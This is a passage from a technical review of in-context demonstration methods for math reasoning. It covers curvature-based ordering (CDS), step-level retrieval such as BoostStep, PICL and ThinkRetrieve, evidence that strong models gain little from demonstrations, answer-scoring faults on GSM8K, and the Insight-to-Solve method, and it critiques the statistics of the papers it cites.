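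The second principle is that each demonstration should lead smoothly to the next. Chung and colleagues embed each demonstration with its solution, so that an ordered prompt becomes a path through the embedding space. At each demonstration eᵢ, the path turns by the angle

θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)·(eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (|eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁| |eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ|) ].

A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0) does not turn, so its turning angle is 0°. If the third point is (1, 1), the angle is 90°, and if the path returns to (0, 0), it is 180°. The curvature of the order is the sum of these angles along the path.

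Chung and colleagues give two reasons to control the order of demonstrations. First, accuracy varied more between random orders as the number of demonstrations grew. Their appendix supports this for Qwen2.5-14B on geometry, where the standard deviation rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.6 with 90. But for Qwen3-14B on number theory, it was 0.9 with 16 and 0.8 with 128. Each standard deviation comes from five orders, too few to detect even a doubling reliably. Second, curvature and accuracy had a correlation of −0.55 over random orders of 128 demonstrations. If this was also based on only five orders per task, the correlation would need to be stronger than −0.88 to be significant.

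### Ordering by smoothness

Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection (CDS), keeps the demonstrations and changes only their order. Checking all orders of 128 demonstrations is impossible, so CDS treats the task like planning a short round trip through many cities:

1. It gives each step from one demonstration to another a cost, the distance between their embeddings plus an estimate of how sharply the path would turn there. Both parts run from 0 to 1.
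2. Starting from one demonstration, it repeatedly moves to the cheapest one left, then reverses stretches of the tour wherever that lowers the total cost.
3. It cuts the tour at its longest step to get a sequence.
4. It repeats this from up to ten starting points and keeps the smoothest sequence.

This takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor. The table gives accuracy with the original order, with CDS, and with CDS using another embedding model, BGE-M3:

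| Model and problems | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 / 81.2 / 80.4 | 74.7 / 78.1 / 78.3 | 75.4 / 80.8 / 76.8 | 75.8 / 76.0 / 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 / 65.6 / 66.6 | 65.8 / 68.3 / 67.9 | 65.1 / 68.9 / 70.4 | 73.1 / 73.9 / 74.3 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 / 89.3 / 88.2 | 91.1 / 92.6 / 91.5 | 88.6 / 92.0 / 88.7 | 91.5 / 91.9 / 91.3 |
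| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 / 85.6 / 85.4 | 88.0 / 87.9 / 87.8 | 86.3 / 87.8 / 87.2 | 90.9 / 90.7 / 91.3 |

The largest gain, which the abstract highlights, is 5.42 points for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. That is 26 questions, or about two standard errors in an unpaired comparison, and it is the best of 16 comparisons. The gain falls to 1.5 points when BGE-M3 is the embedding model. Averaged over the 16 comparisons, CDS gained 1.6 points with the original embedding model and 1.0 with BGE-M3, mostly on geometry. The baseline also uses a single order, which may have been unlucky. Without reordering, GPT-5.2 scored about the same on geometry with 16 demonstrations as with 128.

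The best evidence that a smooth order helps comes from a control in which Chung and colleagues reversed the penalty on turns, so that similar demonstrations stayed near each other but the path between them turned sharply. The smooth order beat this sharp one in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. The sharp order averaged 1.7 points below the original order and the smooth one 1.0 above it, so more of the difference came from the sharp order lowering accuracy.

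## Retrieving an example for each step of the solution

All the methods so far fix their demonstrations before the model starts to write, and most choose them based on the whole query. But a model often fails at just one step, and a pool problem that resembles the whole query may not contain that step. In one GSM8K query, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raises the value of the house by 150%. To find his profit, the solver has to add up the costs, calculate the increase and subtract. The only hard step is recognizing that the 150% applies to the purchase price, not to the $130,000 Josh has spent. A demonstration about repairing and selling a car resembles this query, but it doesn't help with the percentage if the car's value rises by a fixed amount.

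Parts of a demonstration that are irrelevant to the query can also do harm. In an example from *From Harm to Help*, the query and the demonstration both concern numbers made from the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration splits the digits into two groups with sums near 18 to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The query is about divisibility by 22, but the model reused the split without working through the conditions for divisibility.

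In *BoostStep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated how often errors are confined to single steps. They gave GPT-4o-mini the correct solutions and had it classify each wrong answer as the result of a flawed overall approach or a mistake in a particular step. It attributed only 8.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 0.8% of GPT-4o's to the approach. These figures depend on one model's judgment, and the two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. For example, taking 150% of the wrong amount could count as either.

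Individual steps are also easier to match than whole solutions. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) compared solutions for problems from AIME 2025, an American math competition, with solutions in a training set. The nearest whole solutions often differed in structure and approach, but nearly every individual step had a close match.

### BoostStep

BoostStep needs a bank of solved steps. Zhang and colleagues took solutions from PRM800K, a collection of step-by-step solutions to MATH problems, and had GPT-4o divide each into steps, defined as complete, simple inferences. Dividing at every full stop is easier but can split one list of cases into several pieces. On AMC 12, a high-school competition, GPT-4o scored 63.0% with the bank it had divided itself and 56.5% with one divided at full stops. On 500 MATH problems, the scores were 76.4% and 74.8%.

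The model then solves the query one step at a time:

1. It reads the query and the steps so far, and writes a tentative next step without any example.
2. A program compares the tentative step with every step in the bank, using the cosine between TF-IDF vectors, a measure of shared words.
3. If the best match scores below 0.7, the model gets no example for this step.
4. Otherwise, the program puts the matching step into the prompt, along with the problem it comes from and the steps that led up to it.
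5. The model writes the step again, and this version joins the solution.

With s′ₙ₊₁ as the retrieved step, q′ as its problem and s′₁ … s′ₙ as the steps before it, the final version of step i + 1 is

sᵢ₊₁ = argmaxₛ P(s | q, s₁, …, sᵢ, q′, s′₁, …, s′ₙ, s′ₙ₊₁).

The tentative step does not appear in this formula, so it serves only as a search key.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to find the x between 0 and 180 that satisfies tan 53° tan 81° tan x° = tan 53° + tan 81° + tan x°. Its tentative first step gave the tangent of a sum of three angles as the sum of their tangents minus the product of those tangents, which leaves out the denominator. The search found a step that stated the full formula, from a problem in which three angles add up to 180°. On its second attempt, the model wrote the formula correctly, dividing by 1 − (tan A tan B + tan B tan C + tan C tan A). In the next step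 it concluded that 53 + 81 + x = 180, so x = 46.

The answer is correct, but the example is weaker evidence than it seems. The query's equation makes the numerator zero, so the tangent of the sum is zero and the angles add up to 180°. The tentative formula has the same numerator, so it would have given the same answer. The model's output attributed the 180° to the equation's symmetry, which does not justify it.

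Zhang and colleagues tried two other search keys with GPT-4o. MathVision, in the last column, is a set of problems with pictures.

| Search key | AMC 12 | AMC 10 | MATH | MathVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (zero-shot) | 53.6 | 55.8 | 73.4 | 30.6 |
| The query and all steps so far | 56.5 | 58.1 | 73.8 | 31.7 |
| The previous step | 57.2 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 31.0 |
| The tentative next step | 63.0 | 60.4 | 76.4 | 35.2 |

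The first alternative produces a long key in which the current step has little weight. The second assumes that similar steps are followed by similar next steps, which is often false.

### Results against whole-problem retrieval

The main comparison was with zero-shot prompting and with four whole problems retrieved by TF-IDF. Each cell gives GPT-4o's accuracy, then that of Qwen2.5-Math-72B.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Four similar problems | BoostStep |
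| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, 500 problems | 73.4 / 83.0 | 73.8 / 83.8 | 76.4 / 85.2 |
| AMC 12 | 53.6 / 67.4 | 56.5 / 67.4 | 63.0 / 69.2 |
| AMC 10 | 55.8 / 67.7 | 56.7 / 66.8 | 60.4 / 69.6 |
| AQuA | 81.1 / 84.6 | 83.9 / 85.0 | 85.4 / 86.6 |
| MathBench, college | 80.0 / 80.6 | 80.7 / 81.3 | 82.0 / 82.7 |
| MathBench, high school | 77.3 / 82.0 | 79.3 / 82.7 | 84.0 / 84.7 |
| OlympiadBench, text only | 40.6 / 49.7 | 39.3 / 49.9 | 43.3 / 52.7 |

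BoostStep came first in all 14 comparisons. Its average lead over whole-problem retrieval was 3.5 points with GPT-4o and 2.0 with Qwen. Most of the gaps are too small to be strong evidence on their own. The AMC 12 scores are consistent with a test set of 138 problems, so the 6.5-point gap is nine problems, about one unpaired standard error. BoostStep's lead in every comparison is better evidence of a real gain of a few points. A control with random steps from the bank would show how much of that gain comes from the choice of step.

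Zhang and colleagues also made the examples less similar on purpose, by using the fourth-closest match instead of the closest. They turned off the 0.7 threshold for this test, which used GPT-4o:

| Example | MATH, hardest level | AMC 12 | AMC 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (zero-shot) | 50.7 | 53.6 | 55.8 |
| Whole problem, closest | 52.2 | 56.5 | 56.7 |
| Whole problem, fourth closest | 46.3 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
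| Step, closest | 56.0 | 62.3 | 60.4 |
| Step, fourth closest | 52.2 | 61.6 | 58.1 |

Whole-problem retrieval lost 4.4 points on average and fell below zero-shot on all three sets, while BoostStep lost 2.3 points and stayed above zero-shot. The fourth-closest step in a large bank may still be a good match, so this test is mild. The threshold made little difference. Accuracy with the closest steps was 62.3% without the threshold and 63.0% with it on AMC 12, and 60.4% both ways on AMC 10.

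Problems with pictures are much less similar to the problems in the text-only bank. On MathVision, whole-problem retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 30.6% to 28.7%, while BoostStep raised it to 35.2%. On MathVerse, another set with pictures, the scores were 53.2% for both baselines and 54.2% for BoostStep.

### Process In-Context Learning

BoostStep searches at every step, whether or not the model needs help. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Process In-Context Learning*, search only where the model seems to hesitate. Their method, PICL, is for reasoning models, whose long solutions contain words such as "wait" and "maybe". Gao and colleagues analysed over 150,000 tokens of such text and found that these words appear where the model's next-word probabilities have high entropy, meaning that they are spread over many options. PICL uses the words themselves as the signal and works as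 follows:

1. When the model writes one of the words on a fixed list, the program pauses it.
2. The model reads its partial solution and judges whether it is confused. If so, it summarizes the difficulty in a short phrase.
3. An embedding model shortlists the pool problems closest to the query.
4. A second network, a re-ranker, reads the query, the summary and each shortlisted problem together, and scores how well they fit.
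5. The program inserts the best problem, with its full solution, at the point where the model stopped, and the model continues.

On the query about Josh's house, the model without examples calculated the new value as 150% of $130,000, or $195,000, and answered $65,000. With PICL, it added up the costs and wrote "Wait". According to the summary, it might be unsure whether the 150% applied to the purchase price or the total investment. The program then inserted a problem about Tommy, who sells his home for $125,000, 25% more than he paid, so he paid 125,000 / 1.25 = $100,000. Unlike Josh's problem, this one works backward to the purchase price, but it also takes the percentage of that price. The model went on to calculate an increase of $120,000, a new value of $200,000 and the correct profit, $70,000.

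PICL inserts a whole solved problem, whereas BoostStep inserts one step with the steps leading up to it. PICL's shortlist depends only on similarity to the query, so a problem from a different setting may never reach the re-ranker, even if it contains the right step. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defends searching for similar problems first in a related task, judging whether a step is correct. Two similar steps may both use the letter p, for a prime number in one and a probability in the other. BoostStep is more likely to match such steps by mistake because it compares steps directly.

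Gao and colleagues tested PICL on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, both trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Every method except zero-shot could use one demonstration. Each cell gives the Qwen model's accuracy, then the Llama model's.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH, 500 problems | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot | 90.1 / 75.5 | 88.0 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.5 | 50.0 / 46.7 |
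| Random | 89.8 / 73.6 | 87.4 / 66.0 | 82.5 / 72.5 | 46.7 / 36.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 88.4 / 76.0 | 87.4 / 65.4 | 77.5 / 82.5 | 40.0 / 43.3 |
| LMS3 | 90.8 / 75.4 | 87.0 / 66.6 | 82.5 / 85.0 | 43.3 / 46.7 |
| PICL without the check for confusion | 91.1 / 75.8 | 89.0 / 64.2 | 82.5 / 82.5 | 53.3 / 43.3 |
| PICL with a random demonstration | 90.9 / 76.6 | 87.8 / 64.6 | 82.5 / 80.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
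| PICL | 91.7 / 76.9 | 90.2 / 70.6 | 90.0 / 90.0 | 60.0 / 53.3 |

Gao and colleagues highlight average leads of 5.3 and 4.3 points over the best baseline. Those averages weight each test set equally, although the AMC and AIME scores are consistent with sets of only 40 and 30 problems. On these two sets combined, PICL solved six more problems than zero-shot with Qwen and five more with Llama. When every question counts equally, including the full GSM8K test set, PICL beat zero-shot by 2.0 points with Qwen and 2.4 with Llama. These gaps are about two standard errors or slightly less, and the models also sampled their answers at random.

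On GSM8K, inserting a well-chosen demonstration gained only 0.8 and 0.3 points over inserting a random one at the same place. The choice seemed to matter more on MATH, where the gaps were 2.4 and 6.0 points.

Accuracy was generally highest with a single interruption and a single demonstration, and it fell with three or four of either. In the published algorithm, every listed word, such as "wait" or "maybe", counts as an interruption, even if the model then finds no confusion. With the limit set to one, PICL therefore checks only the first such word, and the model gets no help with later difficulties.

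### Searching during longer reasoning

*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) adds a solved problem to a model's reasoning when the model is about to stop reasoning. The model first writes an interim answer, and the program retrieves the solved problem closest to the query and that answer together. The program inserts this problem with an instruction to check again, and repeats the cycle until the model reaches its token limit. The pool has 309,609 synthetic problems, excluding any whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.90 with that of a test problem.

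The "forced thinking" baseline makes the model continue without any example. The scores in the table are averages over five reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH, 500 problems | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary thinking | 91.7 | 90.7 | 37.5 |
| Forced thinking | 91.0 | 91.4 | 42.0 |
| Three similar problems before the query | 91.2 | 90.3 | 37.8 |
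| A random problem at each pause | 91.4 | 91.0 | 42.9 |
| ThinkRetrieve | 93.3 | 92.6 | 47.6 |

ThinkRetrieve had the best score for every model on every set. Choosing examples by similarity scored 1.9 points higher on GSM8K than using random examples at the same places, so the choice does seem to matter here. The 4.6-point gap on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems. Singh and colleagues report each method's best score over several token limits, which somewhat favours the methods tested with several. Including the interim answer in the search raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH only from 90.2% to 91.0%.

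The method in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) searches earlier, once the model has stated its current subproblem. A short phrase inserted into the model's reasoning prompts it to write this statement, which the program uses as the search query. The program then inserts a matching procedure, and the model continues from there.

Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, instead let Llama 3.1 8B decide when to search and what to search for. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2% on GSM8K and from 44.2% to 50.6% on 500 MATH problems. Retrieving once, before the model started its solution, lowered accuracy from the same baselines to 75.8% on GSM8K and 42.4% on MATH.

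In one MATH problem, a search fixed a single step. The model had to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 as far as possible over the integers, set x = 1 in each factor and add the results. Without a search, it reached (x⁴ + 4)(x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1), assumed that x⁴ + 4 had no factors and answered 9. With the search option, it looked up x⁴ + 4, found the factorization (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2) and got the correct sum, 5 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 10.

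Across the whole MATH set, however, retrieval helped in 25 cases and hurt in 25. The 6.4-point gain is 32 problems, so if those 50 cases cover all the problems on which the model searched, the gain came entirely from the other problems, and something else about the new prompt must have changed the model's answers. Shakya and colleagues point out that when the model chose not to search, its accuracy was 63.7%, 19.5 points above the baseline. But the baseline covers all the problems, and the model searched more often on harder ones, from 14.0% of the time at the easiest level to 60.4% at the hardest.

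### Extra cost and wrong tentative steps

BoostStep takes the most extra computation. An eight-step solution needs up to 16 model calls instead of one, and about twice as much generated text. The same computation could be used to try several continuations instead. Zhang and colleagues also tested a tree search in which GPT-4o writes four candidate steps at a time and GPT-4o-mini keeps the best two. Without retrieved examples, the tree search scored 77.8% on MATH, against 76.4% for BoostStep, but only 58.7% on AMC 12, against 63.0%. Using retrieved steps for both writing and judging candidates raised the tree search's scores to 79.4% on MATH and 65.2% on AMC 12.

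PICL's solutions averaged 3,951 tokens, 16% more than the baselines' 3,409. ThinkRetrieve took 33.6 seconds per MATH problem with Qwen3-1.7B, 6% more than the 31.8 seconds for forced thinking. That 6% understates the time it adds to ordinary thinking, because forced thinking is itself long. Qwen3-32B used about 5,500 tokens per problem when it could stop on its own, while both methods in the timing test were allowed 16,000. On GSM8K, the extra thinking and retrieval together gained 1.6 points over ordinary thinking.

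A wrong tentative step causes a different problem because the search key then describes the wrong calculation. In the query about Mara, who puts 30 books on shelves of 5, if the model's tentative step adds 30 and 5, the search is likely to find a correct solution step that adds books, which would reinforce the mistake. This is a variant of misleading by similarity, and neither a clean bank nor a similarity threshold prevents it. The tangent formula was a safer case because a nearly correct formula shares most of its words and symbols with the correct one.

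*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), which used the model's next sentence to search for facts, describes the same danger. If the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, the search may return pages about the wrong university. Before searching, the method therefore deletes the words to which the model gave a low probability, or turns them into a question. That would help with a number or formula the model was unsure of, but not with a wrong operation it chose confidently.

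BoostStep's overall gains suggest that its examples correct more steps than they spoil. Singh and colleagues counted the problems gained and lost with their own method, ThinkRetrieve, using Qwen3-4B on MATH. Of all the problems tested with an allowance of 12,000 tokens, 26.5% were solved by ThinkRetrieve but not by forced thinking, and 2.0% by forced thinking but not by ThinkRetrieve. The reported p-value is consistent with 53 problems gained and 4 lost out of 200, so the test probably covered 100 problems in each of two runs. These problems were probably harder than average, since forced thinking failed at least 26.5% of them but solved up to 93.7% of the full set. Singh and colleagues warn that when a retrieved problem differs from the query in one crucial respect, the model may settle on the same wrong answer every time.

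## Whether the choice still matters for strong models

Many studies of selection compare a new method with random demonstrations but not with a zero-shot prompt. A method can beat random selection by several points and still do worse than no demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, included the zero-shot comparison and found that demonstrations rarely helped recent models, whichever selection method they used. They also found a fault in the scoring of GSM8K that had made demonstrations look more useful than they were.

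### A scoring fault that favoured demonstrations

Cheng and colleagues tested models on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. Their main models had up to 72 billion parameters and included Ministral 8B and models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. In every prompt, with or without demonstrations, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

OpenCompass, the open-source testing framework used in the study, ignores the boxed answer on GSM8K and takes the last number in the model's text instead. On the problem about Marissa's 12-mile hike, the model correctly put 6 miles per hour in the box, but OpenCompass recorded 12, presumably because the model mentioned 12 after the box.

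Demonstrations hide this fault because each one ends with "So the answer is" and a number. A model that imitates this ending writes its answer last, where the scoring program looks for it. Without demonstrations, the model can solve the problem and still be marked wrong. Under the original program, the eight demonstrations by Wei and colleagues consistently beat the zero-shot prompt. After Cheng and colleagues made the program read the boxed answer, the zero-shot prompt scored higher. At first they corrected only the zero-shot scores, which favors the zero-shot prompt in that comparison, but they used the corrected program for every prompt when they tested selection methods.

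They also masked parts of the demonstrations with "xxx" to see which parts raised accuracy under the original program. Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they masked the solutions but kept the closing phrase. It dropped to the zero-shot level only when they masked everything, so the closing phrase alone raised accuracy somewhat, although it contains no mathematics.

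### Seven ways of choosing, compared with none

With the scoring corrected, Cheng and colleagues tested prompts containing eight training problems, using seven methods to choose them: random selection, nearest neighbours, the longest solutions, maximal marginal relevance, a determinantal point process, the bandit method EXPLORA, and Fast-VoteK, which favours a varied set. In most combinations of model, dataset and method, accuracy was about the same as with no examples, or lower.

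Changing the number of demonstrations made little difference for Qwen2.5 7B and 72B. On GSM8K, choosing the demonstrations with the longest solutions beat zero-shot prompting by about 0.2 points, or three questions, in two cases. On MATH, nearly every selection method scored below zero-shot.

Llama 3.1 8B was one of the few models that seemed to gain slightly. Cheng and colleagues compared its errors on GSM8K with and without eight demonstrations:

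| | Wrong with eight demonstrations | Right with eight demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong zero-shot | 91 | 92 |
| Right zero-shot | 91 | 1,045 |

The model made 183 errors zero-shot (86.1% accuracy) and 182 with demonstrations (86.2%), but the demonstrations changed whether the answer was correct on 183 questions. With that many changes, the paired standard error of the gap is about 1 point, so a real effect of 1 or 2 points in either direction could go unnoticed. As in Yan and colleagues' test of 45 single demonstrations, the prompt affects which problems the model solves much more than how many it solves.

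Demonstrations clearly helped Llama 3.2 1B, which is very small, and two 7B models from 2023, Llama 2 and the first Qwen. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B did best zero-shot, so size alone does not explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models learned step-by-step solutions in training, while older ones have to take the pattern from the prompt. This would explain why the methods tested on GPT-3 and Codex showed larger gains.

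Cheng and colleagues tested on GSM8K and MATH, but selection had always made more difference on other collections, a limit their conclusion does not mention. Nearest-neighbour retrieval gained only 2 or 3 points on GSM8K, even with Codex. Its large gains came from MathQA and TabMWP, which contain many near-duplicates, but the study included neither.

### Noise in place of solutions

If strong models don't use the content of the demonstrations, then damaging that content should do no harm. Cheng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. They used three kinds of solutions: the traditional ones, ones by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same developer, and ones by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They damaged the solutions in three ways:

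- They replaced a random half of the tokens with "XXX".
- They shuffled all the words. In one example, a solution about a 360-piece puzzle became a list of words like "pieces", "Kalinda" and "minutes" in no order.
- They replaced every word with "XXX".

Most of these changes did not lower accuracy much. The 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half the solution tokens missing than with the solutions intact. GPT-3, by contrast, lost 48 points on MultiArith when Zhang and colleagues paired the questions with the wrong working.

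The undamaged solutions by stronger models worked better as demonstrations than the traditional ones, and six by Qwen2.5-Max raised the 72B model's accuracy on MATH above zero-shot. In general, though, the stronger models' solutions gave little or no improvement over zero-shot.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. The noise tests show only that the model does not need the solution text, because the damaged prompts printed in the paper still contain the demonstration's question and the instruction to box the answer. The model may still use a good solution when given one, and the 183 changed outcomes for Llama 3.1 suggest that demonstrations do affect the answer.

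The other evidence is that demonstration tokens receive low weights in attention maps of Qwen2.5 7B. In a long prompt, attention spreads over many tokens, so each weight can be low even if the demonstrations' total weight is not.

### A replication in 2026

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found the same kind of scoring fault with a different program. GSM8K's training solutions end with four hash signs and the answer, and many scoring programs search for that pattern. Pushkin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B random training problems as demonstrations, then extracted answers from the same outputs both by searching for the pattern and by asking the model afterwards for the final number alone.

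| Demonstrations | Accuracy, pattern search | Accuracy, asking for the number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

Accuracy in the middle column rises mainly because the model learned from its prompt to write the hash signs that the pattern search looks for, not because it learned arithmetic. With one demonstration, the search found no valid answer in 96.5% of the outputs, although most of them contained the right number. A selection method that happened to favour demonstrations with a clear ending would have scored very well under this program.

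The next table compares prompts for three models from 2024. Mistral trained one of them, Mathstral, for mathematics. Each few-shot score is an average over ten random draws, using the number of demonstrations that scored best. Choosing the best number slightly favours the few-shot columns.

| Model | Zero-shot, problem only | Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | GSM8K's own solutions | The model's own solutions |
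| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

For the last column, the model solved the training problems zero-shot with the added phrase, and Pushkin and colleagues kept only the solutions with correct answers.

Mathstral lost almost 10 points when its demonstrations came from GSM8K. If a new selection method had raised its score from 74% to 80%, that would look like a large improvement over random selection, but the model would have done better still without demonstrations. This is the main practical reason to include a zero-shot baseline.

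The evidence that GSM8K's solutions lower Qwen's accuracy is weaker than the paper's text suggests. Pushkin and colleagues write that Qwen scored at most 83.4% with these solutions, 5.2 points below zero-shot, but their table includes the 87.6% shown above. That is 1 point below the plain zero-shot prompt, a gap that could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, scored 3 points higher with 16 of its own solutions in the prompt than with the best zero-shot prompt.

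Pushkin and colleagues explain the losses as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A demonstration shows the model how to reason, but it also pushes it towards someone else's style and format. Chung and colleagues' many-shot results fit this explanation, since the models in that study also did better with their own solutions than with those from the MATH dataset. So for such models, who wrote the solutions may matter more than which problems they solve.

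Irrelevant details in demonstrations can also distract a model. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) added useless numbers to the demonstrations but kept the solutions correct. For example, a problem about adding 7 marbles to 4 also gave the marbles' weight in kilograms. These demonstrations could lower accuracy substantially, most of all for smaller models.

Demonstrations helped a stronger model, OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, in *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a set of GSM8K-style problems in many languages. Eight demonstrations raised its accuracy by only 0.8 points on the original problems, but by more than 5 points when the queries contained irrelevant information. Adding irrelevant information to the demonstrations as well made little difference. Most other models often did worse with demonstrations than without.

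### Reasoning models and very similar problems

The demonstrations in these tests were mostly short solutions to grade-school problems, which may be too simple to help a reasoning model. *From Harm to Help* tests long, expert solutions. Its pool, OpenThoughts-114k, contains DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning on about 114,000 questions. Each prompt included the pool questions with embeddings most similar to the query's, along with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on them. Three Qwen3 models and two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output then answered the AIME 2025 questions.

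Accuracy fell for all five models, by roughly 6 to 16% with one demonstration and up to 35% with three. These included the two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. An unfamiliar style cannot explain their losses, because they had learned to write in this style.

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough. If they are percentage points, a loss of 6 to 16% is two to five problems, and 35% is ten or eleven. The problems are also competition mathematics, which is very different from the word problems in GSM8K.

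The paper attributes the losses to two mechanisms. The first is copying from a similar problem. In the paper's example, the query about divisibility by 22, the model reused a demonstration's split of the digits 1 to 8 and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18.

This conclusion is correct for a number that uses each digit once. Let O and E be the two sums, so that O + E = 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. Divisibility by 11 requires O − E to be a multiple of 11. Since O + E is even, O − E is also even, so it must be 0 or at least 22 in size. A difference of at least 22 would require one sum to be at least 29, but the four largest digits add up to 26. Hence O = E = 18.

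The model left out the condition that the last digit must be even. Eight groups of four digits add up to 18. Any of them can fill the four alternate positions that include the last one, and each leaves 4! × 4! = 576 orders, so 8 × 576 = 4,608 numbers are divisible by 11. Each group has two even and two odd digits, so only half of these numbers, 2,304, are also divisible by 2. The step that the model borrowed from the demonstration did no harm, but the demonstration was a poor guide because it had no condition on the last digit.

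The other mechanism is that the model fails to transfer a useful method. In one case, the demonstration lists every pair of neighbours that its rule forbids. The query has 16 chairs in a row, and no chosen chair may have two chosen neighbours. Listing the forbidden triples of chairs would have worked. The model instead treated the rule as forbidding any two neighbouring chairs, which wrongly rules out choosing chairs 1, 2 and 4.

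Prompt length may explain part of the loss in accuracy. The demonstrations for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens of reasoning, and the longest had 13,800. Three demonstrations of average length take up over 18,000 tokens, and the experiments limited the context to 32,000. If that limit covered the prompt and the answer together, as it normally does, the models had much less room for their own reasoning. On GPQA, where the demonstrations were about half as long, the losses were also smaller, at 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three.

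The experiment also has no random demonstrations, which would show whether similarity was the cause. Singh and colleagues found that placing three similar problems before the query barely changed accuracy on AIME 2025.

### Extracting the insight and withholding the example

The remedy in *From Harm to Help* is called Insight-to-Solve, or I2S. It uses the demonstration without letting the model copy from it:

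1. The model reads the query and the demonstration's question, and describes how they resemble each other and how they differ.
2. It reads the demonstration's solution and uses the comparison to write down only the strategies that should carry over.
3. It solves the query with these notes. The demonstration's solution is no longer in the prompt.

A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model proposes corrections to its own reasoning, checks them and revises. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the accuracy of a simple vote among answers sampled without any demonstration.

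| Model | Zero-shot | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 39.3 | 44.7 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 42.0 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 50.0 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 51.3 | 62.0 |

GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 34.0% to 48.0%, or about four of the 30 problems. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, less than one problem.

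I2S makes three calls that include the query, so a vote of three is the fair comparison. I2S beat it by 1.3 to 2.7 points, again less than one problem. I2S+ makes roughly as many such calls as a vote of 32, and the vote did slightly better with every model. On AIME, then, the demonstrations added little or nothing beyond what the same computation would have achieved without them. On GPQA, however, I2S+ beat the vote of 32 with two of the three models. GPT-4.1 may have gained so much because it does not write long reasoning by default, and I2S makes it work in stages.

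### A contrary result

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They report that prompts with demonstrations, or with "Let's think step by step", improved reasoning models' performance in 72% of cases, and that one demonstration worked best. On AIME 2024, a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 10.0% without demonstrations, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five.

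Their zero-shot scores are very low, however. In the PICL experiments, apparently with the same 7B model, the zero-shot prompt did far better than any of Ge and colleagues' prompts:

| Distilled Qwen 7B | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ge and colleagues, zero-shot | 35.7 | 6.7 | 17.5 |
| Ge and colleagues, five demonstrations | 81.1 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| PICL experiments, zero-shot | 90.1 | 50.0 | 82.5 |

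Ge and colleagues gave the models a bare "Question: … Answer:" prompt and always took the most probable next token. On AIME 2024, the 7B model wrote an average of 435 reflections per problem, such as "Wait" or "let me double-check", which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop. The 32B model wrote 414 without demonstrations and 2.6 with five. The demonstrations seem to have made up for a prompt that did not suit the models. That helps anyone who has to use such a prompt, but it is little evidence of how demonstrations affect a model that is working normally.

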